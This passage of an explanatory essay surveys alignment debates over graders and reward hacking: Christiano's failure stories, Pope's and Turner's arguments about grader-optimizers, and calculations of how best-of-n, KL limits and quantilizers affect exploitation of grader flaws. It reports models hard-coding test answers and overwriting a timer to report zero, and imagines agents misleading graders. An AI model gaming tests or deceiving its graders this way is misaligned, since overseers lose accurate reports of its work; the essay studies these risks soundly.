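An algorithm's failure in this test does not show that the failure is likely. Christiano told Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves otherwise. One consistent story is enough to reject an algorithm, however unlikely the story is. The grader with five fixed lists fails as soon as someone describes a program that stores the five answers, whether the policy would write such a program once in ten attempts or once in 10^15. A pass is more informative, since it means people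 searched for a failure and found none, though they may have missed one.

Adding detail makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, all ten have about an 11% chance of happening. Other stories may lead to the same bad result by different steps, so the total risk of that result could be much higher. Estimating it would require a list of those stories and their probabilities, which Christiano's method does not need.

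### Objections to Christiano's method

Shah liked the method but doubted that he could apply it. He worried that one can always object that developers don't fully control what an algorithm learns, so a model may fail in a situation they never considered. Christiano replied that he would ask what the model had learned, why that would lead it to kill people, and whether training would favour a different model. He admitted that he can fill in only so many details before he has to make a judgment. Two researchers using the method may therefore disagree about which stories count.

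Christiano expects the method to save time, because inventing one story of how an algorithm could fail is easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. A commenter objected that a successful algorithm has to survive every plausible story. These stories help researchers reject bad algorithms quickly, but showing that an algorithm is safe takes longer. Christiano hopes for convincing arguments, years of failed attempts to find a problem, and then extensive experiments, but he does not expect a proof of safety.

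Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, said the field had made him more pessimistic and asked why it had not done the same to Christiano. People have broken systems that came with proofs of security. Christiano suspected that theorists could easily have described the attacks those proofs did not cover, but that nobody had made this a priority. He also thought that alignment is more about avoiding creating an adversary than about resisting one. He acknowledged that examples of subtle and surprising errors in earlier analyses might change his mind.

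Critics have also called the learned models in his stories unrealistic, since no real network simply simulates physics or derives conclusions from a list of axioms. He answers that an alignment technique that fails on simple kinds of thinking is unlikely to work on complicated ones. This is a reason to use simple cases as tests, not evidence that real networks will resemble them. (ARC has since also pursued an average-case goal, which is to estimate properties of neural networks at least as well as sampling does, averaged over random networks.)

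### How an assumption becomes a forecast

In *My research methodology*, Christiano described egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure. A commenter objected that it is the default result of optimizing for almost anything. Christiano changed the wording but denied that this claim supports a prediction about real attempts to build useful AI. Another commenter compared the situation to bridges. Most possible bridge designs would collapse, but newly finished bridges almost never do, because engineers do not choose designs at random. The reply was that nobody yet knows how to design an AI that would avoid egregious misalignment.

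A review of the same post turns an assumption into a forecast. After telling the story about the cameras, Christiano wrote, "I don't know if or when this kind of reward hacking would happen". He thought it was pretty likely eventually but far from certain, and said it might take a long time. For his purposes, the story only had to be plausible for him to reject the algorithm. The reviewer, who admired the post, summarized this step as an argument that systems trained on human feedback "will have flaws that kill you".

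The reviewer understood the method, and noted elsewhere in the review that what counts as a plausible failure is a judgment call. But the one-line summary omits both the uncertainty and the reason for telling the story. Another reader included both in a summary, explaining that the method can involve exotic scenarios that probably won't happen. Christiano rejected the algorithm because he could not rule out one story, and separately guessed that something like it would probably happen at some point. Someone who saw only the reviewer's line would think he had predicted fatal flaws in every system trained on human ratings.

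## The case that training is not an adversary

Unlike Christiano's method, Yudkowsky's advice to designers depends on the prediction that strong optimization will find the flaws they leave. The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner dispute this prediction. Pope argues that the training algorithm lacks what makes human attackers dangerous. Turner argues that a trained system will look for flaws in its grader only if getting a high grade is its own goal, and that designers can avoid giving it that goal.

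### Attackers adapt, but gradient descent does not

In 2023 Pope replied to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had called it nearly certain that AI would end humanity. Pope put the chance at about 5%. He argued partly that most fields are unlike computer security. If the security mindset helped with many kinds of problems, he reasoned, more people would have practice in it and fewer would find it counterintuitive. He also thought it would be terrible to raise children with that mindset. These comparisons show only that the mindset is sometimes unhelpful, but he also made a more specific argument about adaptation.

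A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks on a computer system will soon block almost none, because attackers drop the methods that fail and concentrate on those that work. Pope, by contrast, considers an alignment technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time very close to a full solution. Gradient descent has inductive biases, meaning that it tends to produce some policies rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Those biases do not shift to defeat a technique after a developer has used it, so no opponent is working to raise the 1% chance of failure.

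Pope expected that developers could reduce the 1% further, for example by training several models and having them check one another. If each of three runs has an independent 1% chance of failing, at least two will fail in about one of every 3,400 attempts. The improvement disappears if the failures have a common cause, such as an error in training data that all three runs share.

Pope accepts that deployed systems have adversaries. ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rules in the vast majority of ordinary conversations, but a clever user could quickly get it to break them. In those cases the user searched for prompts that would defeat the model's training, and the model did not steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts. Pope adds that good values cannot require perfect resistance, because people do not have it either. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, but people usually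 try to avoid such situations. He cares about whether a system moves towards or away from the inputs that would corrupt it.

### A grader that misses 1% of bad outputs

Pope's 99% is the share of training runs that turn out well. A grader that catches 99% of bad outputs has a different kind of success rate, because training consults the grader repeatedly and strengthens whatever passes. Suppose a policy submits 300 bad outputs to this grader, and the grader's errors are independent. The chance that all 300 fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one passes is

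1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

On average, three of the 300 outputs will pass. Three hundred is also a small number for training, since Lyu and colleagues graded 76,800 answers in each run. But a grader's errors are often not independent. If all 300 outputs use the same trick, the grader may treat them all alike, and then there is a 1% chance that all pass and a 99% chance that none do.

Selection can also reduce the share of bad outputs that a grader catches, even without an attacker. If half of 10,000 outputs are good, and a grader passes every good output and 1% of the bad ones, it passes 5,050 outputs, 50 of them bad. If a developer then trains a new policy to imitate only the outputs that passed, about 1% of the new policy's outputs will be bad, and nearly all of these will be of a kind that the grader accepts. The grader caught 99% of the old policy's bad outputs but catches almost none of the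 new policy's, even though nobody has studied the grader and the inductive biases of gradient descent haven't changed.

The developer has still gained a lot, because the share of bad outputs has fallen from 50% to 1%. She would gain much less on a task so hard that most of the outputs that pass are still bad.

Pope's argument therefore applies to a method that a developer uses once to produce a model, but not to a grader inside the training loop. It also weakens if laboratories use the method many times, because each new model is another chance of failure. However, a misaligned model does harm only if someone deploys it without noticing the misalignment.

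Someone also has to find out that a technique works 99% of the time, which another of Pope's points suggests would be difficult. A security tester usually knows whether she has broken into a system, but Pope says alignment researchers seldom agree on whether a result has broken anything. His example is "optimization demons", hypothetical patterns that exploit flaws in a search process to perpetuate themselves. One researcher built a small 16-dimensional problem in which gradient descent produced such a pattern. About two and a half years later, another researcher raised the number of dimensions to 1,000 and got very different results, which weakly suggested that demons are less of a problem in larger systems. Researchers interpreted even this in different ways. Pope uses the episode to argue that security's methods of identifying experts do not suit alignment, but researchers with such unclear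 signals would also struggle to tell a 99% success rate from a 90% one.

### When the trained system is the opponent

A commenter replied to Pope that security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back", and that an AI is by design a system that thinks. Pope answered that the laws governing how training works do not think. He agreed that a misaligned AI would think, and that the security mindset would be appropriate once developers had created one. But he argued that a possible future misaligned AI cannot interfere with attempts to avoid creating it.

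He thought the real problem was how to train an AI that does not game its specifications, and that large pretrained models had brought enormous progress on it. He cited a study in which the language model RoBERTa tended to learn shortcuts from a small set of examples when it had little pretraining, but became more likely to learn the intended linguistic rule as pretraining increased.

The commenter accepted that training does not try to trick anyone. It does search for a program that performs well on a given loss function (the error score that training reduces) and dataset. The commenter thought that few combinations of loss function and data would produce an aligned AI, so a developer needs the security mindset when choosing them. By this point both sides agreed that training is not an adversary but that the AI it produces might be, and they disagreed about how often that would happen.

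Throughout training, the policy writes the outputs that the grader scores, so if it became hostile partway through, the rest of training would involve an adversary. Pope thinks gradient descent is unlikely to create a system that manipulates its own training, partly because such a system would have few ways to influence the process. He also thinks that arguments for this possibility rely on poor analogies with evolution and on unproven claims about inductive biases.

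### Agents whose goal is a high grade

Turner's objection is about what the trained system is trying to do. He and Garrett Baker set it out in 2022 in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, on Turner's website TurnTrout. They imagine an AI with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. The designers want diamonds, so the grader estimates how many each plan would produce. The designers train the actor to care about proposing plans with high scores.

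Suppose this training works perfectly, so that the actor cares about getting high evaluations from the grader, and about diamonds only as far as they bring those evaluations. If some plan would fool the grader into giving a higher score than any real diamond factory could earn, the actor will prefer that plan. It will also look for such plans, because they best satisfy the goal its designers gave it.

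Turner calls such an agent a grader-optimizer, meaning that the grader's output is the main or only thing it optimizes. Many agents use a grader without being grader-optimizers. Suppose someone thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He has graded five plans, but he wants a good day, not a high rating. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

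The grader can be hypothetical. It could be Albert Einstein's judgment of a plan, if he thought about it for a while. An agent that optimizes for his rating would search for plans that would mislead him, even though it has no machine to tamper with. The argument is therefore about misleading a grader rather than altering one.

Turner gives the example of a mother whose son misbehaves at school. In one version, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls him value-child. In the other, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls him evaluation-child. At first the two boys act alike. But evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and he later learns that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans a little higher if they involve the teacher. He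 then spends less effort on his work and more time near the gym teacher.

As he becomes far more intelligent, he finds larger errors. Perhaps strange symbols on a blackboard and a tilt of the head would make his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child could discover this too, but he would have no reason to use it, since drawing the symbols is not hard work.

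A grader's errors do more harm when the search is larger. *Goodhart's Curse* showed that someone who picks the highest of many estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Turner accepts that nobody can avoid this entirely, but he can live with small mistakes. For example, he might reject the best of three research projects because he compared them while in a bad mood. An agent that considers every possible sequence of actions, however, will also consider the sequences that most deceive its grader.

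Turner thinks the difficulty comes from making a high grade the actor's goal, not from the complexity of what people want. A grader for petting dogs or moving one strawberry should be much easier to build than a grader for human values, but he expects a superintelligent actor to fool all of these graders if it searches over real-world plans.

Turner also rejects several repairs. One is to make the grader more intelligent as the actor improves, on the grounds that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. He replies that judging is not easier when the inventor knows how the judge works and designs the plan to mislead it. Another is to accept any plan that scores above a threshold, but many bad plans might score above it too. In a follow-up essay on TurnTrout, his personal estimate was about 95% that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence,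 and about 90% even if the grader is reasonably smarter. Like Yudkowsky, he expects a strong search aimed at a grader to succeed.

Evan Hubinger pointed out an exception to Turner's claim. An actor could not fool a grader that gives a score of one to a single exact sequence of actions, such as sitting on a certain chair and chewing gum in a certain way, and zero to everything else. Turner answered that his claim covers plans that people could not have specified themselves, which are the ones they would want a powerful AI to find.

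### Values that steer a search

In a third TurnTrout essay, Turner denies that value-child would exploit a slight error in his own values the way evaluation-child exploits his mother's errors. The essay treats values as influences on decisions. Someone who values candy has thousands of learned habits, such as reaching for candy when he sees it or planning to get some when he is hungry. He would still value candy if he lost the habit of salivating at the word "candy". Two students can both care about school, one more for the grades and the other more for the learning, and both will probably do well.

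A grader-optimizer searches for the inputs its grader scores highest, so its search favors inputs that the grader greatly overrates. Value-child's concern for hard work affects which plans he thinks of, which he develops further and when he stops searching. An error in this concern may lead him to a poor plan, but he is not searching for the plan that activates the concern most strongly.

Turner adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking will try to avoid being fooled. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that imagining a highly persuasive superintelligence in detail might corrupt its judgment and lead to fewer diamonds, so it will think about better ways of making diamonds instead. In Turner's account of value-child's first day at school, the boy's friends are talking about a video game. He foresees that the conversation will distract him in mathematics class, so he finds an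 excuse to walk away.

Turner called the story speculative, and it describes a possible mind without giving evidence that training produces one. He also conceded that value-child can make serious mistakes. He agreed with a correspondent that the boy might read some popular neuroscience, decide that surgery would make him more hard-working and ask a friend to operate on his brain. But he claims that value-child does not seek out such errors. He also allows that one value may deceive another within the same mind, as when a person who wants a golden laptop persuades himself that buying it will help the economy.

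### Reward as a cause

The value-child argument is about an agent's motives after training, and Turner says explicitly that it is not about grading the agent's behaviour during training. A developer can use a grader to train a policy without making a high grade the policy's goal, as Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

In the kind of reinforcement learning Turner discusses, a reward strengthens the computations in the network that led to it. If a robot puts away some trash and receives a reward, training strengthens whatever made it do so, perhaps recognizing trash and heading for the bin. The robot need not have known that rewards exist. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* compares the loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue.

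Pope applied the same idea to an old dispute. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed that designers give intelligent machines positive reinforcement when people are happy, which the machines would recognize partly from facial expressions. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he denied that Yudkowsky had refuted it, because the objection works only if an agent trained on a reward will try to maximize it. Pope argued that what an agent learns depends on what it did to earn rewards in training.

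A developer could accept everything Turner says about motives and still find that training had produced a policy that exploits a flaw in the grader. If programs that return stored answers pass, the policy may come to write them regularly without having a high grade as its goal.

Turner made this distinction himself on TurnTrout in 2025, after people asked him whether the cheating they saw in language models had refuted his essay. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce outputs that score well, such as storing the expected answers to tests. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He regarded the observed cases as almost entirely specification gaming, which his essay was not about. Commenting as TurnTrout on OpenAI's results with reasoning models, he likewise said that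 the AI was optimizing for things like passing the tests.

The distinction matters less to someone who relies on the grader. A model whose goal is to pass tests and a model whose goal is reward will both submit the stored answers. They will behave differently if they can set their own reward directly or pass the tests in a way that earns no reward.

### Comparing imperfect values with imperfect graders

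Rohin Shah accepted that an AI built to search a large space of plans for the highest predicted rating would choose plans whose ratings were too high, but he asked what the alternative was and why it would be safer. Turner's parable describes value-child, a boy whose mother has succeeded in giving him the right values. The parable therefore compares a flawed grader with flawless values, but if designers could assume perfection, a perfect grader would be safe as well. Shah described an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

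Turner replied that values do not have to be perfect, and that a person can lose parts of a value and still hold it. But Shah was worried about wrong values, not incomplete ones. If the AI once produced pictures of diamonds and its trainers rewarded it because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds, it may now value pictures of diamonds. Or if they rewarded it while it was thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it might later fill the universe with quartz. A wrong value of this kind steers the search just as effectively as the intended one.

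In a later exchange, a commenter on Turner's side argued that designers of a grader-optimizer must both give the actor the goal of high grades and build a grader it cannot fool. Designers of an agent like value-child only have to give it the right goal, after which its own intelligence helps it pursue that goal well. The reply was that both designs depend on the trainers' ability to judge accurately what a model is doing. Without that ability, they will reward the wrong things and instil the wrong values, but if they have it, they already have a good grader.

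The same reply allowed that an 80% solution might be enough to instil good values, while a grader that the agent keeps trying to satisfy might need to be more than 99% right. By the end, both sides agreed that neither design was obviously more promising, though Turner's defender still preferred agents with values of their own.

Turner's argument still leaves an important possible difference: a grader used only in training may not need to be as accurate as one that an agent optimizes against. A grader-optimizer keeps searching as long as it runs, so its grader has to withstand every plan it might devise. A grader used only in training has to judge just the outputs the policy produces there. Some of those may exploit flaws, but the whole set is far smaller than everything a superintelligence could think of. The agent's later behaviour then depends on which values it has learned, and a few early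 mistakes may have given it the wrong ones.

### Graders that change or see more

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suggested that Turner was really objecting to simple, unchanging graders that have to score an enormous range of possible plans. A grader can be as messy as a set of values. For example, it could compare a plan with a billion stored patterns and average their scores, and a designer could probably remove a few of them without making any difference. A grader could also learn from its errors, or mark down a plan that seemed suspicious.

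A grader might also see more than the finished plan. Another commenter imagined a plan to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. A grader who reads only the plan cannot tell whether the sequence is harmful, but one who can also follow the reasoning behind it has a much better chance. Limiting the agent to two or three plans is less reliable, because it doesn't make the agent safer if the process that suggests the plans already favours ones that mislead the grader.

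Byrnes made a further objection that applies to value-child too. An AI that values diamonds will pursue diamonds as it understands them, and its understanding may differ from its programmer's. The programmer may think the AI is exploiting a loophole when the AI thinks it has found an ingenious way to make diamonds. Turner's account avoids this conflict only because it leaves out the programmer.

After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed the disagreement to unclear writing and added his definition of a grader-optimizer as an agent whose main or only goal is the grader's output. With this definition, he can answer the charge that he opposes all graders, but his conclusion also becomes narrower, because a system can use a grader for many purposes without making the grade its main or only goal.

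### Policies that know about reward

A commenter on the 2022 essay challenged Turner's claim about reward more directly. An agent that understands its situation can work out which action will earn a reward, and the commenter expected training to favour this habit. Suppose a policy can honestly solve 900 of 1,000 tasks. If it only tries to do the tasks, it earns 900 rewards. If it also works out what the grader will accept, it can earn some of the other 100 by cheating. The commenter argued that this requires no elaborate exploration, because ordinary rewards are imperfect enough that doing the task differs from earning the reward.

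Turner answered that an agent influences its own training. In his example, past rewards have taught an agent to seek raspberries, and a maze contains a blueberry that gives 100 times as much reward. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it may stay out of the maze because it wants raspberries. Training would then never reward it for eating a blueberry.

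Another commenter objected that an agent able to foresee this could also foresee the larger reward, and would pursue it. The commenter was confident that EfficientZero, a reinforcement-learning system that plans with a learned model of its environment, would take the blueberry. But EfficientZero's designers built it to choose actions by their predicted value. A language model has no such planner built in, so EfficientZero is weak evidence about what a language model would do.

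Turner also argued that selecting for something does not always produce an agent that wants it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their goal. His critic accepted that selection guarantees nothing, but thought that a policy's higher reward was still a strong initial reason to expect training to find it. That seems right when two policies are equally easy for training to reach, because the one that earns more reward then has the advantage. But Turner's argument shows that one may be harder to reach than the other.

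In 2025 he withdrew one of his reasons for thinking that reward-seeking was hard for training to produce. He had argued in 2022 that a goal would have to form early in reinforcement learning to become dominant, and that at that point the system would not yet know what a reward was. But a language model has read about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may have thoughts about earning reward from the start, and training can strengthen them. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* claims that recent models often reason about their evaluation before they cheat.

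Turner gave two other reasons for thinking that reward optimization was more likely than he had believed in 2022. Models may have learned the stereotype that intelligent AIs pursue reward, and may come to act it out. He had also come to think that developers could quite easily train a model to adopt almost any priority, including reward.

He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a reward optimizer on its own. To prove him wrong, someone would have to publish a result in which a trained system chose more reward over completing the task when it could not have both, and did so more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, and it must not have been told to maximize reward or trained on demonstrations of doing so. He set a stricter test for disproving a second prediction, which also requires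 evidence that the behaviour did not come from training on text about badly behaved AIs.

These conditions make the prediction testable, but they exclude most of what a developer with a flawed test suite would worry about. A model could return stored answers on every task without contradicting the prediction. A commenter on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* wrote that OpenAI's o3 seemed to want to "solve the task", but that its idea of solving a task was closer to what earns reward than to what its users intended. The commenter doubted that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could, but expected that, if the trend continued, reinforcement learning would become unsafe for reasons similar to those that make a pure reward optimizer unsafe.

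The same discussion included a case that is hard to classify. A model that was supposed to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. One reader thought this looked like reward optimization. Another replied that the timer supplies information to the reward function, much as a camera would, so the model had changed an input and not the reward.

### Where Turner and Yudkowsky part

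Turner and Yudkowsky both advise designers not to build a system that searches for flaws in its grader. Turner quotes Arbital's non-adversarial principle to support his argument. Pope also wants to avoid creating hostile intelligences, and he notes that Yudkowsky shares this aim but thinks it is much harder to achieve.

They disagree about whether a capable agent must be something like a grader-optimizer. Arbital simplifies the problem of making diamonds by imagining an AI with unlimited computing power that does not reason about itself. Turner thinks this may make the problem impossible, because an AI that examines every plan will come across the ones that deceive it, and if it cannot reflect on its own thinking, it cannot choose to avoid them. He proposes starting with a pretrained model and rewarding it for collecting diamonds, so that it comes to want diamonds and protects that value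 as it grows more capable. He acknowledges that this proposal has open questions.

Yudkowsky and Turner also draw different lessons from the gap that evolution left between human goals and reproductive success. Yudkowsky takes it as a warning that gradient descent will not give an AI the goals its designers intend. Turner uses it to argue that an AI trained on reward need not pursue reward. Both could be right, in which case training would produce an AI that cares neither about its grade nor about what its designers wanted.

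Pope doubts that we can learn much from the comparison with evolution. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for wanting it. Language models learn about human values from their training data, which gives developers something to reinforce. But as Turner came to recognize, the models also learn about reward from that data.

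## How much search it takes to reach a flaw

Yudkowsky, Pope and Turner disagree about what kind of process training is. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats the question as one of degree, and argues that failures from optimizing a proxy matter in proportion to how strongly the proxy is optimized. A developer who takes this view needs to know how rare a flaw is and how strongly her process selects for high grades. She assumes the system will find the flaw only if the selection is strong enough to reach it. The test-suite grader is simple enough for her to calculate this.

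### Drawing many programs and keeping one

If the flaw has base rate p, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of the n programs cheats is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np.

If the probability p that a draw is a cheat is one in a million, best-of-16 selection draws a cheat 0.0016% of the time, while a million draws include at least one about 63% of the time. The same flaw is therefore negligible under best-of-16 selection but a serious problem over a million draws.

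The developer may draw a cheat without keeping it. Suppose 30% of programs sort correctly and she picks at random among those that pass. However many she draws, she ends up with a cheat only about three times in a million, because far more correct programs than cheats pass. If the policy cannot sort, the cheat is the only program that passes, and she keeps it whenever it appears. A grader that gives numerical scores can be worse than the test suite. If it scores the cheat above every correct program, best-of-n selects the cheat whenever it is drawn, even when correct programs are common.

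The p in this formula must be the combined probability of hitting any flaw in the grader. A thousand separate flaws that each turn up once in a billion programs are together as dangerous as a single flaw that turns up once in a million.

### The cost of a flaw in nats

Reinforcement learning has no single n, so the calculation needs KL divergence. For a base policy Q and a new policy P, the formal definition is

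D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all outputs x. If the new policy always cheats, outputs that used to have a total probability of p now have a total probability of 1. This costs at least ln(1/p) nats, and exactly that much if the different cheats keep their relative frequencies. A flaw with p = 10^-6 costs 13.8 nats and one with p = 10^-12 costs 27.6, so a flaw that is a million times rarer costs only twice as much.

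Researchers often use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n to calculate the KL divergence that best-of-n selection produces. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. At most, selection returns the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. A pass-or-fail grader also caps the divergence. If 30% of programs pass, selection cannot move the policy by more than ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats, and no passing program becomes more than about 3.3 times as likely as before.

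Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used best-of-n selection with n up to 60,000, which they put at about 10 nats. Their earlier experiments stopped at n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. A cheat that appears once in a million samples would turn up in 60,000 draws about 6% of the time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares reinforcement learning limited to Δ nats with best-of-n at n = e^Δ. By that formula, 13.8 nats correspond to a million draws for each prompt and 27.6 nats to a trillion.

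Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n can. Doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats of KL divergence. But each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the steps would roughly quadruple it. They also warned against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect its grade, which increases the divergence without bringing the policy closer to a flaw.

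Small changes in a model's behavior add up over a long output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the divergence between two policies over whole outputs is the sum of their divergences at each token. Suppose every token were a choice between two equally likely options, and training shifted each choice to 60% against 40%. The divergence would be about 0.02 nats per token, or 20 nats over a thousand tokens, which is more than the 13.8 nats needed to make a one-in-a-million cheat certain. A limit on total divergence that is loose enough to let training change the style of a long program is therefore also loose enough to let the model cheat.

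Occasional cheating costs far less than constant cheating. If the new policy cheats with probability s and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is

s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

If the starting policy cheats on a task with probability p = 10^-6, a policy that cheats on 1% of tasks has a KL divergence from it of only 0.08 nats, and one nat allows cheating on about 9%. A low KL divergence therefore rules out a policy that cheats on every task, but it doesn't show that exploitation of a particular flaw has stayed rare.

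| Base rate of the flaw | Chance that 16 draws include it | Chance that a million draws include it | Nats to cheat always | Nats to cheat on 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 0.16% | almost 100% | 9.2 | 0.04 |
| 10^-6 | 0.0016% | 63% | 13.8 | 0.08 |
| 10^-12 | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in a million | 27.6 | 0.22 |

When the grader is a reward model, the amount of data it was trained on also limits how much optimization is worthwhile. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly with the square root of either ln M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. With 100,000 comparisons, ln M is about 11.5. The law leaves out a constant, so 11.5 nats is not an exact limit on the useful KL budget, but the law implies that a larger budget eventually stops helping unless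 the developer also collects far more data. One reason may be that a flaw that appears once in ten million samples will probably be missing from 100,000 comparisons, so the reward model has had no chance to learn that it is bad.

### Flaws that training never samples

Having enough nats to reach a flaw does not mean that training will reach it. If a trainer subtracts β times the KL divergence from the grade, the best possible policy gives each output y a probability proportional to

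Q(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the grade. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the policy has no honest way to pass. With β = 0.05, the best possible policy cheats with odds of about 485 to 1 if p is 10^-6, but only about 1 to 2,000 if p is 10^-12. Lowering β to 0.03 raises the odds for the rarer flaw to about 300 to 1. On paper, then, a weak enough penalty makes any flaw worth exploiting.

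Actual training does not compute this ideal policy, and it cannot reinforce a cheat that it never samples. If p stays at 10^-12, the probability that a million samples include a cheat is about one in a million. Training would almost certainly miss the flaw, even if the cheat were well within the KL budget and the grader rewarded it fully.

A run by Lyu and colleagues included 76,800 graded answers. If a cheat appeared at a fixed rate of one in a million answers, a run of that size would have about a 7% chance of including it. At one in 9,200, the combined rate they measured for known judge-fooling patterns, the expected number of cheats is about eight. A single occurrence may not be enough for the model to learn the cheat, since one update may raise its probability only slightly, and later updates on other outputs can undo the increase. Discovery is therefore a real obstacle for very rare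 flaws, but hardly one at a rate of one in ten thousand.

This reassurance holds only if p stays fixed and the policy has to produce the whole cheat at once. Partial credit removes the second condition. Suppose the sorting grader gives a fifth of a point for each of its five tests, and a program has an independent 1-in-250 chance of storing the answer to each test. A program then stores all five answers with probability p of about 10^-12, or one in a trillion. If the grader rewards each stored answer separately, the policy needs only about 50 samples to find the first, because any of the five will do. Once training has made that answer common, finding a second takes about 63 more samples, and the last takes about 250. All five searches take about 570 samples, plus whatever training is needed to make each stored answer common, compared with about a trillion samples under an all-or-nothing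 grader.

A developer can give partial credit for steps towards a cheat without noticing it. She may add intermediate rewards because honest solutions are hard to find, but a score that guides the policy towards a correct program may also guide it towards a cheat. A pass-or-fail grade avoids this, but makes it harder for the policy to learn difficult tasks honestly.

Pretraining can raise p, the chance that a sample is a cheat, far above 10^-12, because a language model has read programs with hard-coded answers. If p is one in ten thousand, a million samples include about a hundred cheats. This rate can also rise during training. If a cheat is common on one kind of task and rare on another, rewarding it on the first may make the policy more likely to use it on the second. A developer who measured p separately for each task before training would miss this increase.

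A model that infers how its grader works makes p nearly irrelevant, because it can write the cheat deliberately on its first attempt.

### Limiting how much likelier any output becomes

A developer who cannot measure p can still limit how much selection multiplies it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a way to do this, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, its estimate of how good their results would be, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. This is a compromise between imitating people and looking for the best possible action.

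No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was in the base distribution. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a and is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

Picking from the top 10% can multiply the expected cost by at most ten, and picking from the top 1% by at most a hundred. If the cost is 1 for a cheating program and 0 for any other, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and p = 10^-6 cheats on average at most once in 10,000 attempts.

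A quantilizer's guarantee is much stronger than a KL limit, because it restricts each output separately instead of restricting an average over outputs. Picking from the top 1% gives a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but a policy restricted only by a 4.6-nat KL limit could cheat on 38% of tasks. Best-of-n selection has the same kind of protection, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends it as a simpler method that is almost as good.

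Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the highest expected utility of any strategy with the same limit on hidden loss. According to *When to use quantilization*, this matters when a designer knows only that the base distribution has a low average hidden loss, which could be concentrated on any action. A strategy that makes one action much more likely may have picked the action that carries all the loss. An agent that subtracts a penalty for unlikely actions from its score can make the same mistake, because it still tends to settle on a single action.

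The argument assumes that actions may be much worse than they appear but not much better. If the hidden losses have a known limit, it may be best to choose the highest-scoring action. If actions can have enormous hidden benefits as well as harms, even a quantilizer has no guarantee. The base distribution may look acceptable only because its benefits offset its harms, and the top 1% might include the harms without the benefits. In that case, only copying the base distribution exactly is sure to match its performance.

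A quantilizer therefore needs a safe base policy. If 1% of the base policy's programs cheat and none sort correctly, the top 1% will all be cheats. If the base policy would cause a disaster once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% could cause one once in 100. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

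Repeated selection also weakens the limit. If a developer applies best-of-10, trains a new policy to imitate the results, and starts again from that policy, each round can multiply a cheat's probability by up to ten, and five rounds can multiply it by up to 100,000. Each round still has to sample the cheat, but this gets easier as the cheat becomes more common. Reinforcement learning resembles this procedure more than it resembles one large best-of-n draw.

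A commenter on *When to use quantilization* gave the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. All teachers have a reason to teach to the test if every extra point raises their bonus, but good teachers who care about real learning can reach a passing score without doing so if that is all the school requires. The reply was that quantilization's guarantee holds only if false performance among the candidates is limited to begin with, and teachers might exploit the test as far as they can. A policy that already writes its programs to please the grader is equally unsafe as a base for quantilization.

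### Errors with light and heavy tails

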